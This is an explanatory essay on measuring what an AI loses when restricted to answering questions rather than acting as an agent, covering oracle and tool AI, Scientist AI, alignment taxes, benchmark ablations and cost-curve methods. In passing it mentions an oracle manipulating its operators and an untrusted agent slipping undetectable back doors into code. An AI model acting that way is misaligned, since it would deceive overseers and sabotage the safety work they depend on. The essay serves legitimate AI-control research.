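# How to measure what an AI loses when it may only answer questions

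## Question-answering AI, agents and the idea of an alignment tax

A question-answering AI is a system that may only answer people's questions. An AI agent takes actions in an environment such as a computer or a web browser, sees the results and chooses its next action, over many steps. Some writers on AI safety have long proposed keeping very capable systems to the answering role, because a system that cannot act has fewer ways to do harm. But when the AI can only answer, some work is done less well, takes longer or needs more human effort, which puts a developer who accepts the restriction at a disadvantage to competitors who sell agents. Experimenters can measure these losses, at least in principle, though the result depends heavily on how they set up the comparison.

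In older writing, an AI that only answers questions is called an oracle AI. "Restricted system" is a plainer name, and it reminds readers that the same underlying model could often do more.

Take a bug in a web shop's software that ships some orders twice. With a restricted system, the programmer copies the error report and the relevant code into a question and asks for a patch, meaning a small set of edits that should cure the fault. The system returns one. The programmer applies it, runs the tests, sees one fail, and then either repairs the rest by hand or writes a second question with the failure pasted in. With an agent, the programmer describes the bug and gives the AI access to the code. The agent searches the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the failure and edits again, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model may be identical in both cases. What differs is who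 connects a proposed fix to the evidence about whether it works. (Intermediate arrangements exist too, such as an AI that may run tests but not change files.)

These comparisons often use three terms. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of one, and researchers usually count tokens to measure how much computing a task used. A scaffold, or harness, is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different systems on the same work.

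### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper finds considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. It reviews ways to control an oracle, including physical isolation, precautions against it manipulating its operators, and limits on which questions are safe to ask. These methods assume a confined system with goals of its own.

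Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the picture was wrong. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critical assessment of a charity that worked on AI risk, Karnofsky pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Nobody needs to confine it. Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent executes A. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. In the web shop, the calculation finds the patch, and the software then either prints it or applies it.

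The data set D matters more in this scheme than it first appears to, because an agent can add to it by acting, for example by running tests. A tool takes D as given and can at most recommend that someone collect more. Karnofsky saw this difficulty and allowed the tool a small, predetermined set of safe data-gathering actions, with human reviewers checking fewer of them as experience accumulated, so the distinction between answering and acting was already slightly blurred in 2012.

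Karnofsky also predicted that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which classed the proposal as a kind of planning oracle. A later LessWrong post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, summarises two of the reply's points, that tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not obvious that anyone should or will develop general AI this way.

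The most developed recent version of question-answering AI is Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of actions open to a system. They want to keep the intelligence and remove the other two. Their design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. The system keeps no memory from one query to the next.

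That last feature matters for measurement. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query, which they want to avoid wherever the system is supposed to stay non-agentic. But a programmer who pastes a failed patch and the test output into a second question is doing much the same thing by hand, more slowly. Depending on how strictly the restriction is read, the programmer could be allowed no follow-up questions or dozens of them.

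*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) narrows the core further, to a Predictor that estimates how probable a given statement is. Its training never rewards it for the effects its predictions have once people use them. Any agency a task requires goes into the scaffold, as explicit code that people can audit. The Predictor also serves as a guardrail by estimating the harm a candidate action might cause. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example similar to the web shop, in which an agentic scaffold proposes deploying a software patch and the Predictor forecasts what would follow. The combined system may well be safer than an ordinary agent, but it still takes actions, so its performance would be a poor measure of what an AI loses when it may only answer questions.

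### The argument that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that tools of any kind will lose to agents, and gives one economic reason and one about intelligence. An experiment has to treat the two reasons differently.

The economic reason is that people are slow. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If human review takes a share h of the time per decision, even an infinitely fast AI makes the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first added a good deal of strength, but by around 2007, according to Branwen,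 teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's errors.

The other reason is that a system that can act can pick the data it learns from, decide how long to work on a hard case, and run the experiment that would settle a question. These abilities would be an advantage even if human labour were free and instant. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games and reached professional strength. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself, which took it through positions that no human game in its data contained. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool, and better where actions help, because an agent can always decline to act and simply answer.

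Branwen says the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Branwen also acknowledges that agency makes systems harder to build, can require much more computing in training, and sometimes uses data less efficiently. These concessions matter because the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while an experiment compares two particular systems. A real agent can spend its budget on the wrong file or break code that worked. On some tasks the measured gap may well be zero or negative, and that would not refute the proof.

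Still, Branwen's essay contains a testable prediction. Given the same model, the agent should usually do at least as well as the restricted system, and Branwen expects the agent's advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable.

Such a test covers only part of the thesis, however. Branwen's "actions" include many things that happen inside a model or during its training, such as attention (the mechanism a network uses to give some parts of its input more weight) and the choice of how much to compute. A restricted system keeps all of these. As Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), developers already use trial-and-error training to teach models to write out a private chain of thought before they answer. A model that may only answer therefore already has much of the benefit Branwen attributes to agency. Forbidding it to act removes the rest,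 which would have come from running tests and opening files. The economic argument depends on the time people spend carrying out the answers, which ordinary benchmark scores don't measure.

### The alignment tax

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra money, developer time or computing needed to ensure that a system is aligned, or the performance lost in doing so, relative to building an unaligned alternative. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Yudkowsky and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to bear the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research to reduce it.

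LessWrong describes two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, a system loses all its performance when it is aligned, so the choice is between deploying an unaligned system and getting no benefit from AI.

The restriction cost is the alignment tax of one safety measure. If an agent achieves A on stated terms and the restricted system achieves R, the restriction cost is A − R, which is zero in the first limiting case and A in the second. The word "alignment" fits a little loosely here, since confining a model to answers limits how it can act on its goals but doesn't improve them.

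An alignment tax can also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety work can make systems more useful, and there is at least one good precedent. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, partly as alignment work, and human evaluators on average preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

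The precedent appears in Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the start of 2023, when Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI. Leike separates costs that the single word "tax" runs together:

- A performance tax is a loss of capability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores a lower Z′, the aligned model pays a performance tax on that capability. Leike prefers to express it as the extra inference compute, the computing spent while the model works, that would bring the score back to Z. Having to generate two answers every time and keep the better one is a tax of 100%.
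- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work itself: researchers, computing, payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is calendar delay. The alignment steps for GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time of the essay OpenAI could do the same in three.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts safety proposals along similar lines, by performance, cost and date.

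Restricted systems differ in which of these taxes they incur. A company that takes an existing model and withholds the scaffold incurs almost no development tax and might even save money, so nearly all its loss is in performance. Scientist AI would need a new training method and a new way of preparing the data, so its builders could face heavy development costs and a long delay before anyone learned how well it performs. Running one of today's models with and without tools measures the company's performance loss but provides very little information about the taxes on Scientist AI.

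### How much a developer can afford

Several of these proposals would first use the restricted system to help make more capable AI safe. Karnofsky expected a tool to help greatly in thinking through the theory of safe AI. Bengio and colleagues would use a Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent can be built and, if so, how. They would avoid using an agent for this work because an untrusted one might, for example, propose code with a back door that the researchers cannot detect.

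For automated alignment work, Leike thinks a performance tax of perhaps tenfold or even a hundredfold might be tolerable. Suppose the computing for this work would cost 1% of what the new AI system costs to develop. A tax of 1,000% would add another 10%, bringing the total to 11% of the development cost. This reasoning holds only if the next generation of systems does not have a much higher tax than the last, because otherwise the taxes compound.

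Companies can bear much less of an alignment tax in commercial markets, where customers can easily switch between model providers. Leike suspects that being even 10% more expensive than a rival could lose a company many customers in the long run. The evidence for this is thin. Leike cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, but acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways. The demand for agents is easier to see. AI companies build them because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It.

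So the same restriction could be acceptable for the research but not for the business that funds it. A developer whose only income is selling answers has to meet the market's standard, while a rich or state-backed one may not have to. Money helps less with delay. If rivals use agents to speed up their own AI research while the restricted developer's safety work depends on people copying patches into files, the safety results may arrive after the systems they were meant for. Leike argues more generally that if alignment research cannot keep up with capabilities, it would force a slowdown or a pause, which would be very hard to coordinate. Bengio and colleagues likewise see global coordination as the only way out of a race that selects for ever more autonomous systems, and they hope governments will find it easier to agree if safer systems can supply many of the same benefits. That hope is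 more plausible if the restriction causes only a small loss, because a large one would mean asking every party to the agreement to give up a great deal.

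## Deciding exactly which two systems to compare

How much a developer gives up depends on what "may only answer" allows. The phrase covers both a model that replies at once and one that first reasons privately for an hour, looks things up and tests its code on a sealed computer. The table below orders the possible permissions from narrowest to widest. Each row includes everything in the rows above it, and the last column uses the earlier example of the web shop that ships some orders twice.

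| Permission | What it adds | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| One reply without tools | The model answers at once, from the question and its training | It proposes a patch straight away |
| Long private reasoning | The model works through the problem in writing before it answers | It traces the order code line by line |
| Many sampled replies | The model answers the same question many times, and a person or program picks one answer | It drafts fifty patches and the programmer chooses |
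| Read-only search | The model looks up documents that the question left out | It reads the payment provider's manual |
| Sealed code sandbox | The model runs programs on an isolated computer | It runs the tests on a copy of the code |
| Conversation with reported results | A person tries the answer and tells the model what happened | The programmer pastes in an error from the live shop |
| Write access to files | The model changes the user's own files | It edits the shop's code |
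| Open-ended action | The model chooses and takes further steps on live systems | It deploys the patch, watches new orders and refunds customers |

The middle of the order is debatable. A search query goes to an outside server while a sandbox run stays inside, so a safety team worried about leaks might allow the sandbox first. Conversation is even harder to place, because a programmer who keeps pasting in results is in effect turning the system into an agent by hand. A study that allows conversation therefore has to fix the number of rounds and specify whether the person pastes in raw output or explains what went wrong.

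Safety proposals differ on what a question-answering AI may do. Karnofsky's tool could take a few approved actions to gather data, which might include using search and the sandbox. Bengio and colleagues want no memory between queries, which rules out a multi-turn conversation. An experiment can't settle what should be allowed, but its result means little unless the experimenters say what they allowed.

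### Each boundary has its own cost

Mathematical proof gives the starkest example. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave models 341 tasks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, they put all the relevant material into one request and allowed no tools or revision. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3. When the same models worked as agents, with files, a library search and the Lean checker, they solved 163 and 148. The restriction lowered the share of tasks solved by 68 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

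But these agents worked in an isolated container without a network, and the graders took only the proof out of it. A safety team that allows a sealed sandbox would class these agents as restricted systems and estimate that the restriction causes no loss.

Further runs on 72 of the tasks show more precisely where the loss comes from. Agents that could read and edit files over many turns, but could not run Lean or search the library, solved one task each. With every tool, Gemini solved 36 to 38 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44. Being able to write files helped almost not at all by itself, and nearly all the gain came from finding out whether a proof worked. Proof is an extreme case because few other kinds of work have a checker that is automatic, strict and harmless to run.

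On some other tasks, most of the gain comes from letting the model read sources. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark whose questions require following citations from one scientific paper to another, tested three models with no tools, with tools for opening papers and following references, and with keyword search as well. GPT-5.3 codex scored 48.6%, 79.3% and 82.5%, respectively. Across the three models, opening papers and following references added 23 to 35 points, and keyword search added only another 3 to 10.

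The same boundary can also matter for one model and not for another. On the visual tasks of *AgentVista* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.4% without tools and the same with only search. With only image-processing tools it scored 17.2%, close to the 17.7% it reached with all tools. Gemini 3 Pro came close to its all-tools score with only search.

Some steps even make the system worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes models that, when given a code interpreter, search numerically for the answer to a competition problem and skip the argument that would justify it. Branwen's proof requires a model to know when not to use its tools, which these models haven't learned.

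### Removing one permission at a time

Many published comparisons change several permissions at once. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models first on answering directly and then with a virtual computer. GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics and fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. The computer provided code execution, file storage and internet access. In one chemistry task, a model downloaded a program that converts compound names into molecular structures, which it couldn't have done in a sealed sandbox. We can't tell from the totals how much of the chemistry gain depended on the network.

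An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and reruns the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the standard rule that the model, instructions, stopping conditions and tasks should stay the same, because otherwise the study measures the combined effect of an unspecified set of changes.

The Lean experiments show why the rule needs an addition. The agents could check a proof by running short pieces of code in a scratchpad or by using a command that compiled the whole project. Gemini solved about 37 of the 72 tasks with both tools, 36 without the scratchpad, 24 without the compiler and 1 without either. An experimenter who removed only one tool at a time would find losses of 1 and 13 tasks, and might expect to lose 14 by removing both. The actual loss is 36, because each tool could largely substitute for the other.

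A study should start with the widest system and move up the table, removing one more permission in each arm. This gives the correct total loss, but the share assigned to each permission depends on the order of removal. If the scratchpad is removed first, it accounts for 1 lost task and the compiler for 35. If the compiler is removed first, it accounts for 13 and the scratchpad for 23. The sensible order is the one a real safety policy would follow.

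### The EverydayBench ablation

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested a boundary near the bottom of the table. It collected 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products, planning trips or finding a studio to rent within a budget. The agent delivers files, and a judge model scores each part of the work from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for that task. A task passes if the overall score reaches 85% and no part scores below 3.

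The ablation ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent scaffold, on a sample of 25 tasks. In one arm the agent could only search the web, while in the other it could also use a computer, including a browser. The average rubric score was 77.4 with search only and 78.4 with computer use. The agent passed 8 of the 25 tasks (32.0%) in each arm.

The agent used the browser to sort listings by price, switch a shop's language and currency, and fill in a travel insurer's quote form, but its finished work scored about the same as it did without the browser. This is evidence that when the product is a researched document, permission to operate web pages may add little to permission to read them.

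The experiment is poor evidence about pure answering because both systems were agents. The search-only system still chose its own steps, ran over many turns, read what it found and wrote files. Neither system was limited to a single reply, so the 1-point difference doesn't measure whatever a system would lose by giving up search, the agent loop and files.

Nor can 25 tasks exclude a large gap at the boundary that the study did test. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the two pass rates is

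1.96 × √(2 × 0.32 × 0.68 / 25) ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 points either way. A true gap of 20 points would be consistent with the tie. Both arms attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow the margin, and the rubric scores probably locate the difference better than the pass rates because they count partial success. Two further arms suggest some caution even there. With no browser but full network access from the command line, the agent scored 79.0 when it had 3,000 seconds and 73.5 when it had 900. The time limit made more difference than the browser.

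### Restricting a finished model or training one only to answer

Both arms used the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This comparison suits a company that already has a capable model and wants to know what it would lose by withholding the scaffold. A developer that never trains agents faces a different loss, because its model will have learned from different experience.

Let A be the agent's score, R₁ the score of the same weights when they may only answer, and R₂ the score of a model trained only to answer. A company that restricts its agent to answering loses A − R₁, while a developer that trains an answer-only model instead loses A − R₂. A same-weights test understates the second loss if training as an agent also improves plain answers, because R₁ is then higher than R₂. It overstates that loss if the agent's developer neglected or damaged plain answering, making R₁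 lower than R₂.

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment that allows both subtractions. They took two open Qwen models and trained each in two ways on the same kind of general reading tasks. In one version, the model worked inside the virtual computer, with the background documents stored as files, and in the other it received everything as text and just answered. They then tested the trained models on six subjects. The table gives the two losses in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

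| Model and subject | Same weights (A − R₁) | Separate training (A − R₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, mean of six subjects | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, mathematics | 12.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, chemistry | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, mean of six subjects | 6.9 | 6.8 |

The same-weights test underestimates the loss by about a quarter for the smaller model, while for the larger one the two methods' results match on average. Consistent with this, training in the virtual computer raised the number of self-checking phrases in each of the smaller model's plain answers from 20 to 37 but hardly changed the number in the larger model's. However, both models are much less capable than frontier models, and the training tasks were designed to make a model explore files. A developer committed to an answer-only system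 would presumably choose better training material, which would raise R₂.

Other studies suggest that training a model to use tools or act as an agent can raise, lower or barely change its scores when it only answers questions. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual model used zoom and crop tools early in training and later stopped using them on its own. A version that never had the tools finished 1.1 points lower, at 58.1%. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), learning to use tools barely affected plain answering, with two models' scores on school mathematics problems changing by −0.2 and +0.3 points. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) found that the effect depends on the training method. A form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only on agent tasks produced the study's best average scores on mathematics and science questions. Training the same model to imitate recorded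 agent behaviour cut its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 6.9 points.

A comparison can also overstate the loss when a model has been trained for one way of working. A possible example comes from *AstaBench* (2025), in which Ai2, a non-profit research institute, tested scientific assistants. GPT-5 did much better than earlier models in a generic agent loop but worse than they did in three of Ai2's specialised systems, including one for answering questions from the literature. Ai2 speculates that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for the generic loop.

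Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open coding models in different scaffolds. One model solved 49.7% of a set of real software issues in the scaffold that had supplied its training data and 20.4% in a minimal scaffold. They attribute the gap to fine-tuning (further training on a narrower kind of data), because the scores of models without it varied by fewer points between scaffolds. Their case is weaker in proportional terms. Between the same two scaffolds, the untuned Qwen3-32B's score fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, a loss of almost three quarters. A tuned version scored higher in both and lost just over a quarter, falling from 52.6% to 37.6%.

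Models don't always depend on their scaffolds, either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) tested one set of weights in eight scaffold configurations and reports that its abilities transferred well. All these tests move a model from one agent system to another, not from an agent scaffold to a plain question, so they make overstatement plausible but don't show how large it would be for a restricted system.

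Choosing the wrong agent would have the opposite effect, making the loss look too small. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that its developers first trained for reasoning, without any tool-use data. Even after some agent training, it did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks than a Qwen model given the same training. Adding tool-use data at the earlier stage closed much of the gap. An experimenter who puts a scaffold around a model specialized for answering questions would therefore be testing a weak agent.

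An estimate for something like Scientist AI requires training a separate answerer with comparable data, computing and skill. Until someone does this at the frontier, the size of the correction is unknown, and the small models above don't even show whether it is positive or negative.

### Equal elicitation

Even with the right two systems, an experimenter can favour one by putting more effort into elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, scaffolds and settings to get a model's best performance. *AutoSaddler* (2026), a method that automatically rewrites an agent's scaffold based on its failures, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a benchmark of assistant tasks from 30.0% to 35.6% without changing the model. If experimenters tuned their agent this way but left the restricted system with a first-draft prompt, they would count those 5.6 points as part of the loss caused by the restriction.

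Small choices in setup can greatly change the result of the comparison. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about long documents. It scored 60.5% as a plain answerer with the documents in its prompt. With a virtual computer, it scored 61.8% when the documents were stored as files, but only 11.9% when they were pasted into the prompt.

Huang and colleagues report that on EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol passed 39.0% of tasks in Codex and 32.5% in a rival scaffold, Qwen Code. They attribute such gaps to the scaffold, but the Codex run used the model's high reasoning setting and the Qwen Code run used medium. At medium, the model passed 28.6% in Codex, three tasks fewer than in Qwen Code.

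A fair rule is to give both arms the same tuning hours, development tasks and amount of prompt search. The development tasks must be separate from the test tasks, and the people doing the tuning should be equally skilled and motivated in both arms. Equal spending during the test is a separate condition. In the restricted arm, people can tune how much the model reasons, what form the answer takes and which background material goes into the question. In the web shop, a programmer who pastes the wrong file into the question will get a bad patch because of that mistake in the question.

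Spending equal hours on both systems doesn't remove the head start that agents already have. Companies continuously refine their agent products, developing the models and scaffolds together. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, came with an update to Codex. For one coding benchmark, OpenAI gave the model instructions similar to those it receives in Codex, though OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the benchmark. In *CoTrace* (2026), the same model weights solved 24.7% of a set of software issues in a third-party scaffold and 35.0% in the scaffold developed with them.

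An experimenter could start both arms from bare, generic software, which removes the head start but may leave the agent weaker than anything a competitor would sell. Sometimes the agent loses little. When Arnal and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, it solved 211 of the 341 proofs in their own simple loop and 218 in Claude Code, Anthropic's polished product. But the effect varies widely between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, and found values from 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. It recommends testing each model in several scaffolds. To measure the restriction cost, an experimenter would also need to try several good ways of asking the question.

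## Expressing the gap in points, money or months

Even when two systems are tuned equally well, the restriction cost A − R isn't a single number, because each system's score depends on how much it may spend in dollars, tokens or time. A restricted system can spend more by reasoning longer or drafting more answers, and an agent can by taking more steps. Each system therefore has a score curve s(x), where x is the amount it spends and s(x) is its grade on one task or the share of tasks it solves. Spending must be measured in the same unit for both systems.

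A July 2026 note by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, lists ways to compare such curves. The note mainly compares AI agents with people, but most of its definitions also apply to comparing an agent with a restricted system. METR recommends including every cost in x, even the cost of running experiments, and telling each system its budget in advance. Someone who has a week for a job starts it differently from someone who has a day, so a system's score after spending the first $10 of a $100 budget may differ from its score with a total budget of $10.

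### Two invented curves

Suppose the two systems have these curves, where x is dollars spent per task and scores are out of 100:

restricted system: R(x) = 30 + 10 log10(x)

agent: A(x) = 20 + 20 log10(x)

The numbers are invented. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points to the restricted system's score and 20 to the agent's. The agent starts lower, perhaps because it spends its first dollar exploring the web shop's files, while the restricted system spends it all on writing the patch.

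| Spent per task | Restricted system | Agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| $10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| $100 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The last column is the score gap at equal spending, A(x) − R(x). An experimenter who tests at $1 will correctly report that the restriction improves results, and one who tests at $100 will correctly report a loss of 10 points. Most published benchmarks give a score at one fixed budget. METR considers this good enough when the curves soon level off, since any generous budget then gives about the same gap. When the curves keep rising, the report has to state the budget next to the result.

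This gap is undefined when one system can't use the full amount of money being compared. A model limited to one immediate reply might use only a few cents, however much is available. The usual remedy is to treat its curve as flat beyond that point. This is fair unless the buyer could have spent more on the restricted system, for example by asking for fifty drafts.

The two curves cross at $10, the largest budget at which the restricted system scores at least as well as the agent. METR calls the equivalent point for an AI and a human the expenditure horizon. The curves never cross if the restricted system is ahead at every budget, and the crossing is hard to locate if their slopes are similar. If the agent gained 12 points per tenfold increase in budget instead of 20, the curves would cross at $100,000, and an error of one point in the agent's starting score would move the crossing by a factor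 of about three.

### The price of the same score

A buyer who needs work of a certain quality will care more about what it costs to get it from each system. The spending ratio at equal score is the least money the restricted system needs to reach a target score, divided by the least the agent needs. In the example, reaching 50 points costs $100 with the restricted system and $31.60 with the agent, a ratio of 3.2. Reaching 60 points costs $1,000 and $100, a ratio of 10. For any target s the ratio is 10^((s − 40)/20), so the restricted system is cheaper below 40 points.

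Leike's performance tax is the extra spending in this ratio, so a ratio of 3.2 is a tax of about 220% and a ratio of 10 is a tax of about 900%. Leike's limits for what a developer can afford apply to this extra spending, so they can't be compared with a gap in points.

A single cost ratio is enough only if one system has to spend the same multiple of what the other spends at every score. METR sees some reason to doubt that this holds between successive generations of models, because newer models also reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price. If permission to act also puts new scores within reach, a ratio measured at an easy target will understate the loss at a hard one.

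The ratio has no finite value when the restricted system never reaches the target. Suppose its curve levels off at 55 points because the remaining bugs show up only when someone runs the code. Reaching 50 points still costs 3.2 times as much, but the system can't reach 60 at any price. In practice, an experimenter sees only that the system had not reached 60 points when the money ran out. If that happened at $5,000, the result to report is "more than 50 times", since the agent needed $100. Dropping such targets and averaging the rest would understate the loss, because it would discard the cases where the restriction adds the most cost.

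### What each system is worth at its own best budget

Most buyers would spend on each system until further improvement was no longer worth the money, rather than give both the same budget or demand the same score from both. METR's expenditure-adjusted score compares systems this way, but it requires someone to decide how much a better score is worth.

The simplest assumption is that every point is worth v dollars, so the net value is v × s(x) − x. An extra dollar raises the restricted system's score by 10/(x ln 10) points, where ln is the natural logarithm. That gain is worth less than a dollar once x exceeds 10v/ln 10, or about 4.3v, so this is the restricted system's best budget. The agent's best budget is twice as large, about 8.7v.

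| Value of one point | Best budget, restricted | Best budget, agent | Agent's lead in net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.34 | $8.69 | −$1.94 |
| $10 | $43 | $87 | $81 |
| $100 | $434 | $869 | $1,806 |

At $10 a point, the restricted system is worth $420 per task and the agent $501, so the restriction costs the buyer $81, the value of 8.1 points. If a point is worth less than about $1.56, the buyer does better with the restricted system. Branwen expects the agent's advantage to be largest where the work is most valuable. This example shows the same pattern, but here it follows from the slopes of two invented curves.

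Net value is undefined until someone puts a price on the score. It also has no maximum if every extra dollar spent buys more than a dollar's worth of improvement. A constant price per point is often unrealistic. Half a patch may be worth nothing to the web shop, in which case a restricted system that scores 50 for half-finished work is worth far less than the formula gives.

### Percentages near the ends of the scale

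The invented agent reaches 100 points at $10,000. After that, its lead in points can only shrink as the restricted system catches up, even if the agent would have pulled further ahead on harder tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, discusses such floor and ceiling effects and notes that a score of zero seldom means complete inability, nor does 100% mean complete mastery.

Differences in reliability are also hard to see in percentage points when success rates are close to 100%. Suppose the agent fixes 99.9% of the web shop's bugs and the restricted system fixes 99%. The gap is 0.9 points, the same as between 50.9% and 50%, but the restricted system leaves ten times as many bugs unfixed. For such cases, METR suggests converting the success rate p into −log10(1 − p), the logarithm of the failure rate with its sign reversed. This counts the "nines" of reliability: 90% is 1, 99% is 2 and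 99.9% is 3. On this scale the two systems are one unit apart, while 50% and 50.9% differ by less than 0.01.

The value of an extra nine of reliability depends on the work. Lewis suggests that the last fraction of a percent may be nearly all that counts for an autopilot's control inputs, whereas any success rate above zero might be transformative for scientific breakthroughs. In the web shop, an extra nine matters little if the tests catch every bad patch and a second attempt is cheap, but a great deal if bad patches reach customers.

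Small benchmarks can't measure many nines. A system that solves all 100 tasks in a benchmark has an infinite score on this scale, but the result shows only that its failure rate is probably below about 3%, which means at least about 1.5 nines.

The log failure rate is little use near 0%, where success rates of 0.1% and 1% both convert to almost zero. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, work near both 0% and 100%. A 50% success rate gives odds of 1 to 1, and 80% gives 4 to 1. In the Lean proof tests by Arnal and colleagues, the choice of measure changes which model lost more. GPT-5.6 Sol lost slightly more percentage points than Gemini 3.7 Flash when both had to work without tools, but the restriction divided GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of success by 91 and Gemini's by 137. Gemini's figure is fragile, because the model solved only three proofs without tools, and a fourth would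 have lowered the figure to 102.

Lewis warns against treating any of these scales as a measure of ability itself. A system with twice the odds of success on a set of maths problems isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses task length instead of points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent may finish in much less than two hours.

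For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives an equation for the chance of success that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. An experimenter could fit h for a restricted system too, by running it on the same tasks.

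Take an agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a restricted system with one of 2 hours, and let β be 1 for both (again, invented values). The fourfold gap in horizon then looks quite different in percentage points, depending on the tasks:

| Human time for the task | Restricted system | Agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% | 14 |
| 4 hours | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 64 hours | 3% | 11% | 8 |

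In every row, the agent's odds of success are four times the restricted system's, but a benchmark of short tasks or very long ones would show a small gap between the two systems.

The horizon gap can depend on the reliability a buyer needs. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 2 hours for this agent and 30 minutes for the restricted system. If the restricted system's success fell off more steeply, with β equal to 2, its 80% horizon would be one hour, and the gap would be twofold instead of fourfold. METR found that giving all models the same slope predicted unseen results best. But those models all worked as agents, so an experimenter would need to check whether a restricted system has the same slope.

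### From a horizon gap to months

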